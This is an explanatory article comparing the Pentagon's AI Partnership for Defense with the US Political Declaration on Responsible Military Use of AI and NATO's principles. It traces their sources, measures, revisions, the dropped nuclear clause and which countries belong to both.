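# The AI Partnership for Defense and the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

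## What the partnership and the declaration are

The AI Partnership for Defense and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy are two American initiatives on how armed forces should adopt artificial intelligence (AI). The partnership is a forum where the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, has brought together officials from allied and partner defence institutions since 2020 to exchange experience. The US State Department issued the declaration in 2023, and other governments can endorse it. Both initiatives draw on the Pentagon's work on AI ethics, and many countries have joined both, but different departments run them and no formal link between them is known.

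The partnership is more than two years older than the declaration, so its founding papers could not have mentioned it. The declaration could have named the partnership but does not. In the full text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs hosts, the endorsing states promise to promote the declaration's measures "in other fora on related subjects", without naming any forum.

American officials have also spoken of the two as separate things. In March 2024 Matthew Kuan Johnson, the chief architect of the Pentagon's online toolkit for responsible AI, gave an industry panel reasons for optimism about international work on responsible AI. Johnson listed the declaration, the partnership and an upcoming international summit as three items, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). A panel remark is thin evidence, but Johnson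 worked in the office that runs the partnership and had just addressed a meeting about the declaration, so was well placed to know of a connection.

### The partnership

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's AI office at the time, held the partnership's first meeting on 15 and 16 September 2020. Thirteen countries took part: the United States, as host, seven European countries (Britain, France, Estonia and the four Nordic states of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden), and Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Israel (JAIC, 2020). In Breaking Defense's *13 Nations Meet on Ethics for Military AI* (2020), Mark Beall, the JAIC's strategy chief, called the meeting historic because, as far as Beall knew, nobody had brought these countries together in one group before.

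Ethics came first on the agenda. In February of that year the Pentagon had adopted five principles, under which its AI systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The delegates spent the two days discussing how to define such principles and how to build them into the way a military develops and delivers AI systems. The State Department later drew on the same ideas for the declaration.

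The organisers wanted the partnership to include practical cooperation as well as discussion of ethics. The JAIC said members would compare their policies, approaches and difficulties in adopting AI. It said that over the following year the group would also work towards frameworks and tools for sharing data across borders, developing systems together, and interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together. The JAIC also saw the partnership as a "marketplace" for policy ideas, where countries could coordinate their approaches to military AI.

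Interoperability is an aim of both the technical and the ethical work. Stephanie Culberson, who led the JAIC's international work, argued in JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* (2021) that interoperability requires organisational reform, joint infrastructure and, in particular, a shared ethical framework. Two armies can hardly share a decision-support tool if one cannot test it or lets commanders use it in ways the other forbids.

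Rivalry with other powers was plainly part of the case for the partnership, although Beall insisted in 2020 that the United States was not building a bloc against anyone. Mark Esper, then defence secretary, had repeatedly denounced China and Russia over their military AI, and by May 2021 the JAIC was arguing that allies needed to align their AI work "in an era of great power competition". Neither point makes the partnership an anti-Chinese alliance.

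In the same 2021 release, the JAIC announced that Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore had joined that month, raising the membership from 13 to 16. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took over from the JAIC in 2022. The partnership still had 16 members in August 2025, when CDAO (2025) described its eleventh meeting. The Pentagon has since renamed the office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the office's mission stays the same and that existing programmes continue, which presumably includes the partnership.

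The members are defence ministries and armed forces, which send senior officials and technical experts. At the October 2021 meeting, for example, the British delegation came from the government's defence science laboratory, the new Defence AI Centre and a Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum* (2021). Such delegates can take good ideas back to their institutions, but they do not normally commit their countries to anything, and nothing in the published accounts of the meetings suggests that the partnership has asked them to.

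The partnership adopts no rules. Its sessions consist of presentations, case studies and roundtables. In the Pentagon AI office's (CDAO's) account of the seventh meeting, in June 2023, John Turner, then the office's acting deputy head for policy, treated the lack of uniformity as a strength, praising the partnership for letting partners learn from others and adopt solutions that suit their own circumstances. Nearly all of this comes from the hosts' press releases, which are good evidence for dates, membership and stated aims, but much weaker evidence for how useful anyone found the meetings.

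### The declaration

The State Department launched the declaration on 16 February 2023 at the first Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in The Hague. Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023) reported that Bonnie Jenkins, the department's under secretary for arms control, invited all states to join. The partnership's organisers, by contrast, looked for "like-minded" defence partners.

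At first, nobody publicly endorsed the declaration. In April, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that it could "easily die on the vine" without serious American effort (CNAS, 2023). *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey published by the American Society of International Law on 30 October, still recorded no announced endorsers.

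On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, dates the revised text to 9 November. On 13 November, the U.S. State Department named 45 states alongside the United States in a statement with the same title as the declaration.

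Counts of the signatories differ slightly. About a week later, the Pentagon's news service gave 47 in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). The difference may be the Dominican Republic, which is missing from the State Department's list but appears among the signatories in CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). By March 2024, Breaking Defense counted 53 states besides the United States.

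The November text has ten measures, on matters such as legal review, testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. They apply to "military AI capabilities", a deliberately wide term. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, explains that the term covers decision support, intelligence analysis, payroll and software that helps choose whom to promote, as well as weapons. Shawn Steene helped develop the declaration, so the commentary is good evidence of what its drafters meant. It is also advocacy, since one of its stated goals is to promote the declaration.

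Steene worked at the Pentagon, so the declaration was never purely a State Department product. But Steene's post was in the office of the under secretary for policy, and the partnership belongs to the Pentagon's AI office. The Pentagon's part in the declaration therefore does not directly link the declaration to the partnership.

A government that endorses the declaration publicly commits to applying the ten measures when it develops, deploys or uses military AI, and to releasing "appropriate information" on how it is doing so. It also agrees to support other efforts towards lawful and responsible use, continue discussions with the other endorsing states, help refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to the rest of the world. Steene and Jenks stress that endorsement involves work inside the armed forces as well as a political gesture, because the first measure is for states to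 make sure that their militaries adopt and implement the principles.

Unlike a treaty, the declaration is non-binding, so it neither adds to nor changes an endorsing state's obligations under international law. A government that endorsed it and then skipped the testing it calls for would be breaking a public promise, and other endorsers could complain, but that alone would not break international law. International humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, binds states whether or not they endorse the declaration. The declaration creates no inspectors and sets no deadlines, and each state judges for itself what information is "appropriate" to release.

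The declaration's non-binding form was controversial. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for years under a UN convention on conventional arms, and a clear majority want a binding agreement. The United States does not, and the talks' consensus rule has kept the results modest. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* quotes an official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, who called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine the effort towards a treaty.

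The fear is reasonable, since a government asked for a binding commitment can point to a nonbinding one instead. But endorsing the declaration does not oblige a state to oppose a treaty. The text is "without prejudice" to discussions in other forums. Austria joined Brazil and Chile in 2018 in proposing negotiations on a binding instrument, and it endorsed the declaration in November 2023.

The declaration's follow-up process stopped with the change of US administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in February 2026.

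### The REAIM Call to Action

The Hague summit also produced the REAIM Call to Action, which readers often mistake for the declaration because both texts came out at the summit on the same day, are non-binding, and concern the responsible military use of AI. A news item from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) confused the two. It reported that the United States had proposed a declaration, and shortly afterwards that the United States and China had signed "the declaration" with more than 60 other nations. China had actually signed the Call to Action, and it is not among the states that the State Department listed in November 2023 as endorsing the declaration.

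The Call to Action was issued by the summit, not by the US government. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the event with South Korea as co-host, and about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* says 57 governments endorsed the text, while Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* puts the number at more than 60. They included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. Israel, a founding member of the partnership, did not endorse the text.

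The content also differs. REAIM (2023) has 25 points and invites industry, research institutes, international organisations and "others" to support it along with governments. Much of it acknowledges risks and encourages research and dialogue. On national policy, it invites states to develop their own frameworks and principles, whereas the declaration lists ten measures that endorsing states say they will implement.

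Mallory Stewart, then the State Department official in charge of arms control, distinguished the declaration from REAIM by who takes part. She told Breaking Defense that the declaration takes a "government to government perspective" and gives officials a setting to discuss practical difficulties among themselves. REAIM, the summit where the State Department launched the declaration, also includes activists and other outsiders. In this respect, the declaration is closer to the partnership than to REAIM.

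### NATO's principles

NATO's defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021, between the two American initiatives (NATO, 2021). Its six principles of responsible use, which NATO presents as a baseline for its members, closely resemble the Pentagon's five.

| | AI Partnership for Defense | Political Declaration | NATO principles of responsible use |
|---|---|---|---|
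| Date | First meeting September 2020; 16 members since May 2021 | Launch February 2023; revised text November 2023 | October 2021 |
| Owner | Pentagon AI office (JAIC, then CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office) | US State Department, with Pentagon involvement | NATO |
| Participants | 16 defence institutions | The United States and 45 other states on 13 November 2023; open to all states | NATO and its member states |
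| Form | Recurring forum that adopts no rules | Non-binding text with ten measures | Six principles within an alliance strategy |
| Purpose | Exchange of practice on adopting AI; interoperability | International norms for responsible military use of AI | Common baseline for members; interoperability |

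## What the texts have in common

Most of the declaration's measures and most of NATO's principles restate principles that the Pentagon adopted for its own use in February 2020. The texts are similar because they share this source, which predates the partnership.

### The Pentagon's five principles and NATO's six

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, recommended ethical principles for AI in October 2019, after 15 months of consultation with industry, universities, government and the public. Four months later the Pentagon adopted five principles, for combat and non-combat uses alike. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives them in full. In substance they are:

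- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** relevant personnel understand the technology, and can see and audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- **Reliable:** each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
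- **Governable:** the department designs AI to fulfil its intended functions, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to allow people to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

NATO's list of October 2021 follows four of the five principles almost phrase by phrase. Both texts use the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and both require well-defined uses, testing across the entire life cycle and the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. NATO changed "traceable" the most, turning it into "explainability and traceability", with less about documentation and more about making AI understandable.

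NATO also added lawfulness as a separate principle, covering human rights law as well as the law of war. The Pentagon did not, but it announced its five principles as building on existing law, including the law of war and treaties, so NATO's addition makes less practical difference than it appears to.

The survey *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* calls the two lists "substantially similar". *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence* (Clark, 2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, said in June 2023 that the likeness was "not an accident". He attributed it to shared values and a shared perspective on when to use AI. He stopped short of saying that NATO copied the Pentagon, but the wording is so close that NATO's drafters very probably had the Pentagon's list in front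 of them.

NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024 and kept all six principles. Most of the new material is about putting them into practice. NATO now wants standards, assessment templates, review processes, and facilities for testing whether an application complies with the principles. A separate NATO plan for autonomous systems applies the same six principles to any such system that uses AI.

### The declaration's ten measures

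The table compares the November 2023 measures with the two older lists. Steene and Jenks name a direct source only for measure D, so the other matches are based on similar wording.

| Declaration measure | Pentagon principle | NATO principle |
|---|---|---|
| A. Ensure that the armed forces adopt and implement the declaration's principles | None | None |
| B. Take steps such as legal reviews to keep AI use lawful; consider using AI to protect civilians better | None | Lawfulness (first half only) |
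| C. Have senior officials oversee high-consequence AI | None, but see Directive 3000.09 below | None |
| D. Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | Equitable | Bias mitigation |
| E. Ensure that relevant personnel exercise appropriate care | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability |
| F. Make methods, data sources and documentation transparent to defence personnel and auditable by them | Traceable | Explainability and traceability |
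| G. Train the people who use AI or approve its use | Traceable (in part) | Explainability and traceability (in part) |
| H. Give AI explicit, well-defined uses and design it for them | Reliable; governable | Reliability; governability |
| I. Test AI rigorously across its life cycle; check that self-learning systems stay safe | Reliable | Reliability |
| J. Have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch a system off | Governable | Governability |

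Seven of the ten measures, D to J, have at least a partial counterpart in both lists. The match is loosest for measure G. The Pentagon wanted relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, which implies training, but the declaration also names automation bias as a risk. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking.

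Measure A has no counterpart in the older lists because it is an instruction to adopt the other measures. Neither older list includes the second half of measure B, on using AI to improve the protection of civilians. They also lack measure I's specific check on self-learning systems, although their testing requirements would arguably cover it.

### One measure in full: unintended bias

The Pentagon's "equitable" principle reads in full, "The Department will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities." Measure D of the declaration reads, "States should take proactive steps to minimize unintended bias in military AI capabilities." Steene and Jenks write that the measure is based on the Pentagon's principle and is very similar to NATO's. Steene helped develop the declaration, so this is very direct evidence of borrowing.

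The only substantive change is from "deliberate" to "proactive". The February version of the declaration still had the Pentagon's "deliberate", while NATO's principle uses "proactive". In the CNAS commentary on the revision, Michael Depp took the new word as a sign that states should fix bias before it appears. But the word may simply have come from NATO. More than half of the endorsing states are European, and NATO's members had agreed on "proactive" two years earlier. The change suggests, but does not prove, that the negotiators used NATO's text as well as the Pentagon's.

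Steene and Jenks explain that measure D covers only "unintended" bias because armed forces sometimes want a bias. Under the measure, an army could build a tool for screening promotion candidates that deliberately favours air defence officers or people with language skills. If the tool also unintentionally marked down women, the army should find and reduce that effect. The drafters chose "minimize" because they thought nobody could eliminate unintended bias.

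### Senior review and Directive 3000.09

Measure C has a counterpart in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, but not in the Pentagon's ethical principles. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, three weeks before the State Department launched the declaration.

The directive adds a review by senior department officials to the usual testing and legal checks, but it does not ban any weapon. Horowitz described the process in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of a think-tank event. Several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the armed forces field it. Some categories are exempt, such as systems that defend a US base against many missiles at once.

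Steene and Jenks cite these reviews as an example of what measure C means. Horowitz likewise saw a "through line" from the directive and other Pentagon policies to the declaration. Sasha Baker, then under secretary of defense for policy, said the declaration "builds on" the department's AI principles and its policies on autonomous weapons. Her statement was carried by JBSA News, a military base's news site.

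The declaration adopts the directive's idea of senior review but not its procedure. Measure C is wider than the directive because it covers any AI with high-consequence applications, which could include software that recommends targets or interprets intelligence. It is also far looser, because it does not specify which officials must approve a system or at what stages, and it lets each government decide which applications are high-consequence. A state could satisfy it with a much lighter process than the American one.

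### What changed between February and November 2023

The February text had twelve practices, reprinted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). The revision turned ten of them into measures A to J, moved the promise to continue discussions to the closing commitments, and dropped the practice on nuclear weapons. *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (2024), by Georgetown University researcher Lauren Kahn, describes the revision as consolidating the twelve practices into ten principles, but no two practices merged.

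Endorsing states still undertake to "pursue continued discussions" in the Declaration's closing section, so Depp's commentary is wrong to treat that promise as abandoned. The Declaration no longer says that those discussions should consider how to apply the practices to exports of military AI.

Several of the practices that survived became softer:

- States should now take "appropriate" steps to ensure that they use AI lawfully, where the February text had "effective" steps.
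- Senior officials no longer have to oversee "all" high-consequence AI, although their oversight should now be effective and appropriate.
- The duty of care no longer mentions "appropriate levels of human judgment". Measure G still expects users to make "context-informed judgments".
- States no longer have to publish their principles for military AI, only their commitment to the declaration and "appropriate information" on carrying it out.

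The most significant softening is in measure J. Under the February version, states were to design military AI so that it could detect unintended consequences and people could disengage or deactivate it. The November version replaced this with "appropriate safeguards" and listed those abilities as examples. The Pentagon and NATO both require the abilities, so the declaration is weaker than its sources on this point. The change has some justification, because the measures apply to payroll software as well as to weapons, and Steene and Jenks argue that safeguards should be proportionate to the harm a failure could cause. But the drafters could have kept the firmer wording for weapons.

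Other changes strengthened the text. The warning about automation bias and the passage on protecting civilians are new. Measure A now has armed forces adopt "these principles", where the February text would have let each state write its own. Measure F now requires development methods and data to be transparent as well as auditable. Depp rightly considers this last change a stronger commitment, though it also restores what the Pentagon had written in 2020. The transparency is strictly internal, and Steene and Jenks stress that the measure gives nobody outside a state's own defence establishment a right to inspect anything.

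Depp judged the wording changes either improvements or "exceedingly minor". That seems right for most of them but too generous for the new measure J.

### The nuclear clause

Under the dropped practice, states would keep people in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording covered more than the order to launch, since "informing" the decision would presumably include interpreting warnings of an incoming attack.

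The nuclear clause repeated a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made in a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It did not come from the Pentagon's ethical principles, NATO's principles or Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* (2023) pointed out that the directive did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* called the clause the declaration's "one significant innovation". Removing it brought the declaration closer to the older Pentagon and NATO lists.

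At the declaration's relaunch on 13 November 2023, Bonnie Jenkins gave the official explanation that consultations with allies had suggested the subject needed "much more discussion" (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). Depp gives a more specific reason, writing that many of the signatories were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimise the weapons.

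The two accounts are compatible, but Depp's cannot be complete. In September 2024 the REAIM summit in Seoul produced a Blueprint for Action containing the same wording, and more than 60 countries endorsed it. At most nine of them could have been nuclear powers, so dozens of non-nuclear states accepted the wording less than a year after it was removed from the declaration. The extra months of discussion may have helped, or some governments may have found the wording easier to accept in a document that was not American.

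In Lawfare, an online publication, Depp and Kahn both wanted the United States to pursue the commitment elsewhere. Depp accepted that removing the clause would hardly affect American policy, since the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already required human control. But Depp considered nuclear command among the most consequential uses of AI and argued that the clause would have restrained the signatories. Depp thought the better venue was the regular talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, followed by approaches to India, Pakistan and Israel. Kahn proposed a separate commitment by the nuclear powers and thought it could be "an easy win" because the United States, Britain and France already followed the principle.

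The immediate loss was smaller than this criticism implies. When Depp wrote, no nuclear-armed state other than those three had endorsed the declaration, and all three had already made the promise in 2022, so keeping the clause would not have committed any new nuclear power. It would have been useful as a norm that dozens of other governments supported and could have pressed Russia and China to accept.

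Later diplomacy restored part of what the dropped clause had covered. Su and colleagues report that Pakistan and the three Western nuclear powers endorsed the Seoul text. China did not, but in November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly stressed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower than the dropped clause because it covers only the decision itself, not the systems that inform it.

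### Did the partnership shape the texts?

The partnership may have influenced NATO's principles. Delegates at its first meeting discussed how to define ethical principles 13 months before NATO adopted its own. By the time NATO did so, nine of the partnership's 16 members were NATO allies. The JAIC also coordinated how the Pentagon put its five principles into practice. The delegates must have heard about those principles, and some may have used what they heard when their governments negotiated at NATO.

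There is no direct evidence that the partnership contributed to either text. JAIC's account of the first meeting describes officials sharing lessons and best practices but doesn't mention drafting. NATO says that it based its principles on "Allied approaches and relevant work in applicable international fora". The partnership could be one of those forums, but so could the UN talks on autonomous weapons. For the declaration, Steene and Jenks credit many people in the Defense and State departments "along with allies and partners", without naming a forum. Kahn mentions the partnership, but describes it as a place for sharing practice and considers its reach of 16 countries too limited.

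The texts could easily have been just as similar without the partnership, so their shared wording does not show that it influenced them. The Pentagon published its principles almost seven months before the partnership first met, so NATO's drafters could read them without attending any of its meetings. The United States also took part in NATO's negotiations and wrote the first draft of the declaration.

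Better evidence would be an idea that is missing from the Pentagon's list, came up in the partnership, and later appeared in NATO's principles or the declaration. NATO's additions, such as lawfulness and explainability, are the natural candidates. But the partnership has published no principles of its own to compare them with, and NATO's members had other material to draw on, such as the French defence ministry's 2019 report on military AI.

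The partnership may still have contributed indirectly to the declaration. Horowitz said in 2024 that the Pentagon's policy office led on how the department's AI work related to the rest of the government, while the AI office focused on speeding up adoption. The two offices still worked together on some policy questions. Officials from the AI office could have brought lessons from the partnership into the drafting, but drafting records or minutes would be needed to show that they did.

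## Which countries belong to both

When the US State Department relaunched the declaration on 13 November 2023, it listed 46 supporting governments, including the United States. Fourteen of them, about 30%, belonged to the partnership. Israel and Norway were the only two of the partnership's 16 countries not on the list.

Which countries belong to both depends partly on admission rules. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) classifies the declaration as open to new members and the partnership as closed. But in Defense News' *For US and allies, prepping for AI warfare starts with the data* (2021), the JAIC's Stephanie Culberson described an "open door" to more allies, although the members wanted to agree on admission standards first. The partnership stopped growing after the three admissions that May.

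The last column of the table gives the earliest date by which each country is known to have endorsed the Declaration, though the country may have endorsed it earlier.

| Country | In the partnership since | NATO member | Endorsed the declaration by |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | September 2020 (host) | Yes | Issued it in February 2023 |
| Australia | September 2020 | No | 13 November 2023 |
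| Canada | September 2020 | Yes | 13 November 2023 |
| Denmark | September 2020 | Yes | 13 November 2023 |
| Estonia | September 2020 | Yes | 13 November 2023 |
| Finland | September 2020 | Since April 2023 | 13 November 2023 |
| France | September 2020 | Yes | 13 November 2023 |
| Israel | September 2020 | No | 29 October 2024 |
| Japan | September 2020 | No | 13 November 2023 |
| Norway | September 2020 | Yes | Not by 26 March 2024; unconfirmed since |
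| South Korea | September 2020 | No | 13 November 2023 |
| Sweden | September 2020 | Since March 2024 | 13 November 2023 |
| United Kingdom | September 2020 | Yes | 13 November 2023 |
| Germany | May 2021 | Yes | 13 November 2023 |
| Netherlands | May 2021 | Yes | 13 November 2023 |
| Singapore | May 2021 | No | 13 November 2023 |

### How the list of endorsers grew

The declaration kept gaining supporters after its relaunch, but slowly. Including the United States, it had 46 endorsers in mid-November 2023 and 51 by early January 2024. Michael Horowitz gave the second figure in DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024). A law firm's notice, Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), puts the number at 54 for the endorsing states' first meeting that March.

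In October 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, put the number of endorsements of the Declaration at "almost 60", according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024). Natorski gives 58 for the end of that year. That number is probably close to final because the follow-up process stopped in 2025.

Natorski does not name the 58 countries. Press reports and the CNAS commentary identify seven that joined after the November list: Bahrain, the Dominican Republic, Ethiopia, Israel, New Zealand, Panama and Ukraine. If the 58 include the United States, as the earlier totals do, five newcomers remain unidentified.

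Including Israel, at least 15 of the partnership's 16 countries had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, making up 26% of the 58 endorsing countries. If Norway was one of the five unidentified new endorsers, all 16 had endorsed it, and the share was 28%. Either way, the partnership's share fell slightly as the number of endorsing countries grew.

### Israel and Norway

Israel endorsed the declaration between late March and late October 2024. In his CNAS commentary of 26 March, Michael Depp counted it among the nuclear-armed states that had not signed. By 29 October, DefenseScoop had used archived copies of a web page to identify Israel as one of the newest endorsers. By then, Israel had been in the partnership for about four years.

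Israel confirmed its endorsement in a reply to the UN General Assembly's December 2024 request for states' views on military AI. It said that it had "recently endorsed" the declaration and looked forward to joining future meetings. The reply is undated, but Israel probably sent it in the first half of 2025, since the Secretary-General's summary of such replies, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), is dated 5 June.

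Israel's reply also lists practical measures that states should take. It repeats, almost word for word, the declaration's measures on legal reviews, oversight by senior officials and appropriate care by personnel. It omits those on bias, auditing, training, well-defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure. Israel presented its list as a selection of basic, widely shared principles, so the omissions are not a formal reservation. But most of the omitted measures are the ones that would give engineers and testers specific tasks.

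Norway was an active member of the partnership. According to the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, Norway's defence ministry co-hosted the seventh meeting in June 2023, and the defence minister, Bjørn Arild Gram, opened it with the head of the CDAO. Five months later, Norway was absent from the State Department's list of countries endorsing the declaration. In March 2024, Depp wrote that Norway had yet to sign and that Washington should make it a top priority, along with the Philippines. Depp worried that a country that regards autonomous systems as dangerous might refuse to let its forces operate alongside them.

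It is unclear whether Norway has endorsed the declaration since then. Norway's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to UNGA resolution 79/239* (2025), dated 11 April, sets out its position on military AI at some length but never mentions the declaration. This is weak evidence that Norway has not endorsed it, because the submission also does not mention NATO's AI strategy, which Norway did agree to. The submission's six national principles even follow NATO's closely, except that training replaces bias mitigation and "control" replaces governability.

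Norway's submission contains some possible reasons for staying out of the declaration. Norway insists on "meaningful human control", a phrase the declaration does not use, and supports developing "adequate regulation" of military AI. It also wants states to publish their national strategies, while the November 2023 text of the declaration omits an earlier call for states to publish their principles. None of this would have prevented Norway from endorsing the declaration, since Austria endorsed it while wanting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

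The two cases show that a country could help found the partnership, and even host its meetings, without endorsing the declaration.

### The overlap with NATO

A larger share of NATO's members than of the partnership's endorsed the declaration. Of the 31 countries in the alliance in November 2023, all except Norway and Poland were on the State Department's list. The share was higher still in the European Union, where 26 of the 27 members were on the list and only Poland was missing.

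These figures make the partnership's 14 out of 16 look much less remarkable. Ten of its countries were in NATO at the time, and nine of them had endorsed the declaration. Of the 21 NATO members outside the partnership, 20 had endorsed it. Belonging to the partnership made no visible difference within NATO.

Outside NATO, belonging to the partnership might have made countries more likely to endorse the declaration early. Five of the partnership's six non-NATO countries had endorsed it by mid-November. These were Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden, which had not yet joined the alliance. Israel had not endorsed it. Few other countries outside Europe were on the list. But six is a small sample, and these are rich countries with close defence ties to the United States, which American diplomats would surely have approached early anyway. New Zealand, a similar country outside the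 partnership, endorsed the declaration within about four months.

Eleven of the partnership's countries now belong to NATO, up from nine when it adopted its principles. They make up about a third of the alliance's members. The other five are Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

NATO cooperates with most of these five countries, but none of them has a vote on its strategy or principles. In the partnership, they are members alongside the United States and ten of its NATO allies. The JAIC's Mark Beall expected the partnership to appeal to countries that wanted to exercise and work with the American military, according to Defense One (2020). He spoke of sharing data and talent, and of common "ontologies", meaning agreed ways of labelling and organising information so that one country's software can use another's data. Culberson said the Pentagon wanted the countries it might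 have to fight alongside to take safety and ethics seriously.

In the partnership's first months, Megan Lamberth, a researcher at CNAS, told Defense News that members could gain access to broader shared datasets and that staff exchanges might ease the Pentagon's shortage of AI specialists. The partnership discussed data quality at the 2023 meeting that Norway co-hosted, but the CDAO did not mention a shared dataset.

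### Who acts for a country

A country that belongs to both may be represented by different people in each. The partnership's members are defence institutions, while the declaration is endorsed by whole governments, in many cases probably through the foreign ministry. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that preparing for the endorsing states' first meeting had been useful in itself, because governments had to work out whom to send and which agencies should be represented. Apparently some had endorsed the declaration before deciding who would be responsible for it.

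In Australia, the defence department clearly knew and cared about the endorsement. Paul Robards, its chief data integration officer, told DefenseScoop in October 2024 that signing was "part of Australia's commitment to building trust with our partners and allies". Building that trust is a reason to join each initiative, even if the other did not exist.

Nor can a list of endorsers show whether anybody has carried out the measures, since that work happens inside the armed forces.

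### The absent powers

A common complaint about the declaration is that the countries whose military AI most worries Washington have not joined. Wang, who covered the relaunch for the South China Morning Post, noted that several leading AI developers had joined but China had not. In March 2024 Breaking Defense listed Russia, Iran, North Korea and India as missing too, along with most Arab and Muslim-majority countries. Depp, who supported the declaration, argued that "talking only to those who already agree does little to change behavior" and wanted more effort spent on undecided governments in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia.

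The State Department answered that it wanted broad agreement on normal practice, which does not depend on winning over rivals first. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense denied that the endorsers were "a US-NATO 'usual suspects' list" and said that less wealthy countries could use the meetings to "get ahead of the issue" before they bought military AI. Kahn called the declaration a crucial step towards international standards.

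The official's denial was only partly right. Of the 46 governments on the November list, 37 belonged to NATO or the European Union or were American treaty allies in Asia and the Pacific. The other nine included Armenia, Libya, Malawi and Singapore. The denial fits the countries that joined later better, since none of the seven known newcomers was in NATO.

Widespread practice can put some pressure on a country that stays out, but China can gather its own supporters. In October 2023, a few weeks before the declaration's relaunch, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that stresses national sovereignty. Natorski reports that around 40 states, mostly from the Global South, have taken part in its workshops. The initiative covers AI in general, so it is not a direct rival to the declaration, but it gives governments that distrust American leadership an alternative. The United States dealt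 with China separately. DefenseScoop reported that Horowitz acknowledged that China and Russia had not joined and pointed to planned talks with China on AI safety.

The complaint also leaves out countries that have joined and are using AI in war. Ukraine has experimented with AI-guided attack drones, and Israel has a system called Gospel that helps designate targets for lethal strikes, as Breaking Defense noted some months before Israel endorsed the declaration. If the declaration changes what armed forces do, the effect should be visible in these countries. But the declaration lets each government decide what to publish, so outsiders have little chance of finding out whether Israel has changed how it tests or oversees Gospel.

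## What officials did with the forum and the declaration

The partnership has met at least 11 times since 2020, and its last publicly recorded meeting was in June 2025. The states that endorsed the declaration held one full meeting, in March 2024, and their follow-up work stopped when the US administration changed. Staff of the Pentagon's AI office took part in both, but there is no published account of either group passing work to the other.

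### The partnership's meetings

| Meeting | Date | Host | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15–16 September 2020 | Pentagon AI office | Ethics principles |
| 2 | January 2021 | Pentagon AI office | AI-ready data |
| 3 | 26–27 May 2021 | Pentagon AI office | AI-ready workforce |
| 4 | 20–21 October 2021 | UK Ministry of Defence | Governance of AI |
| 5 | 2–3 March 2022 | Canada's defence department and armed forces | Partnerships with industry and universities |
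| 6 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 7 | 7–8 June 2023 | Pentagon AI office and Norway's defence ministry | High-quality data |
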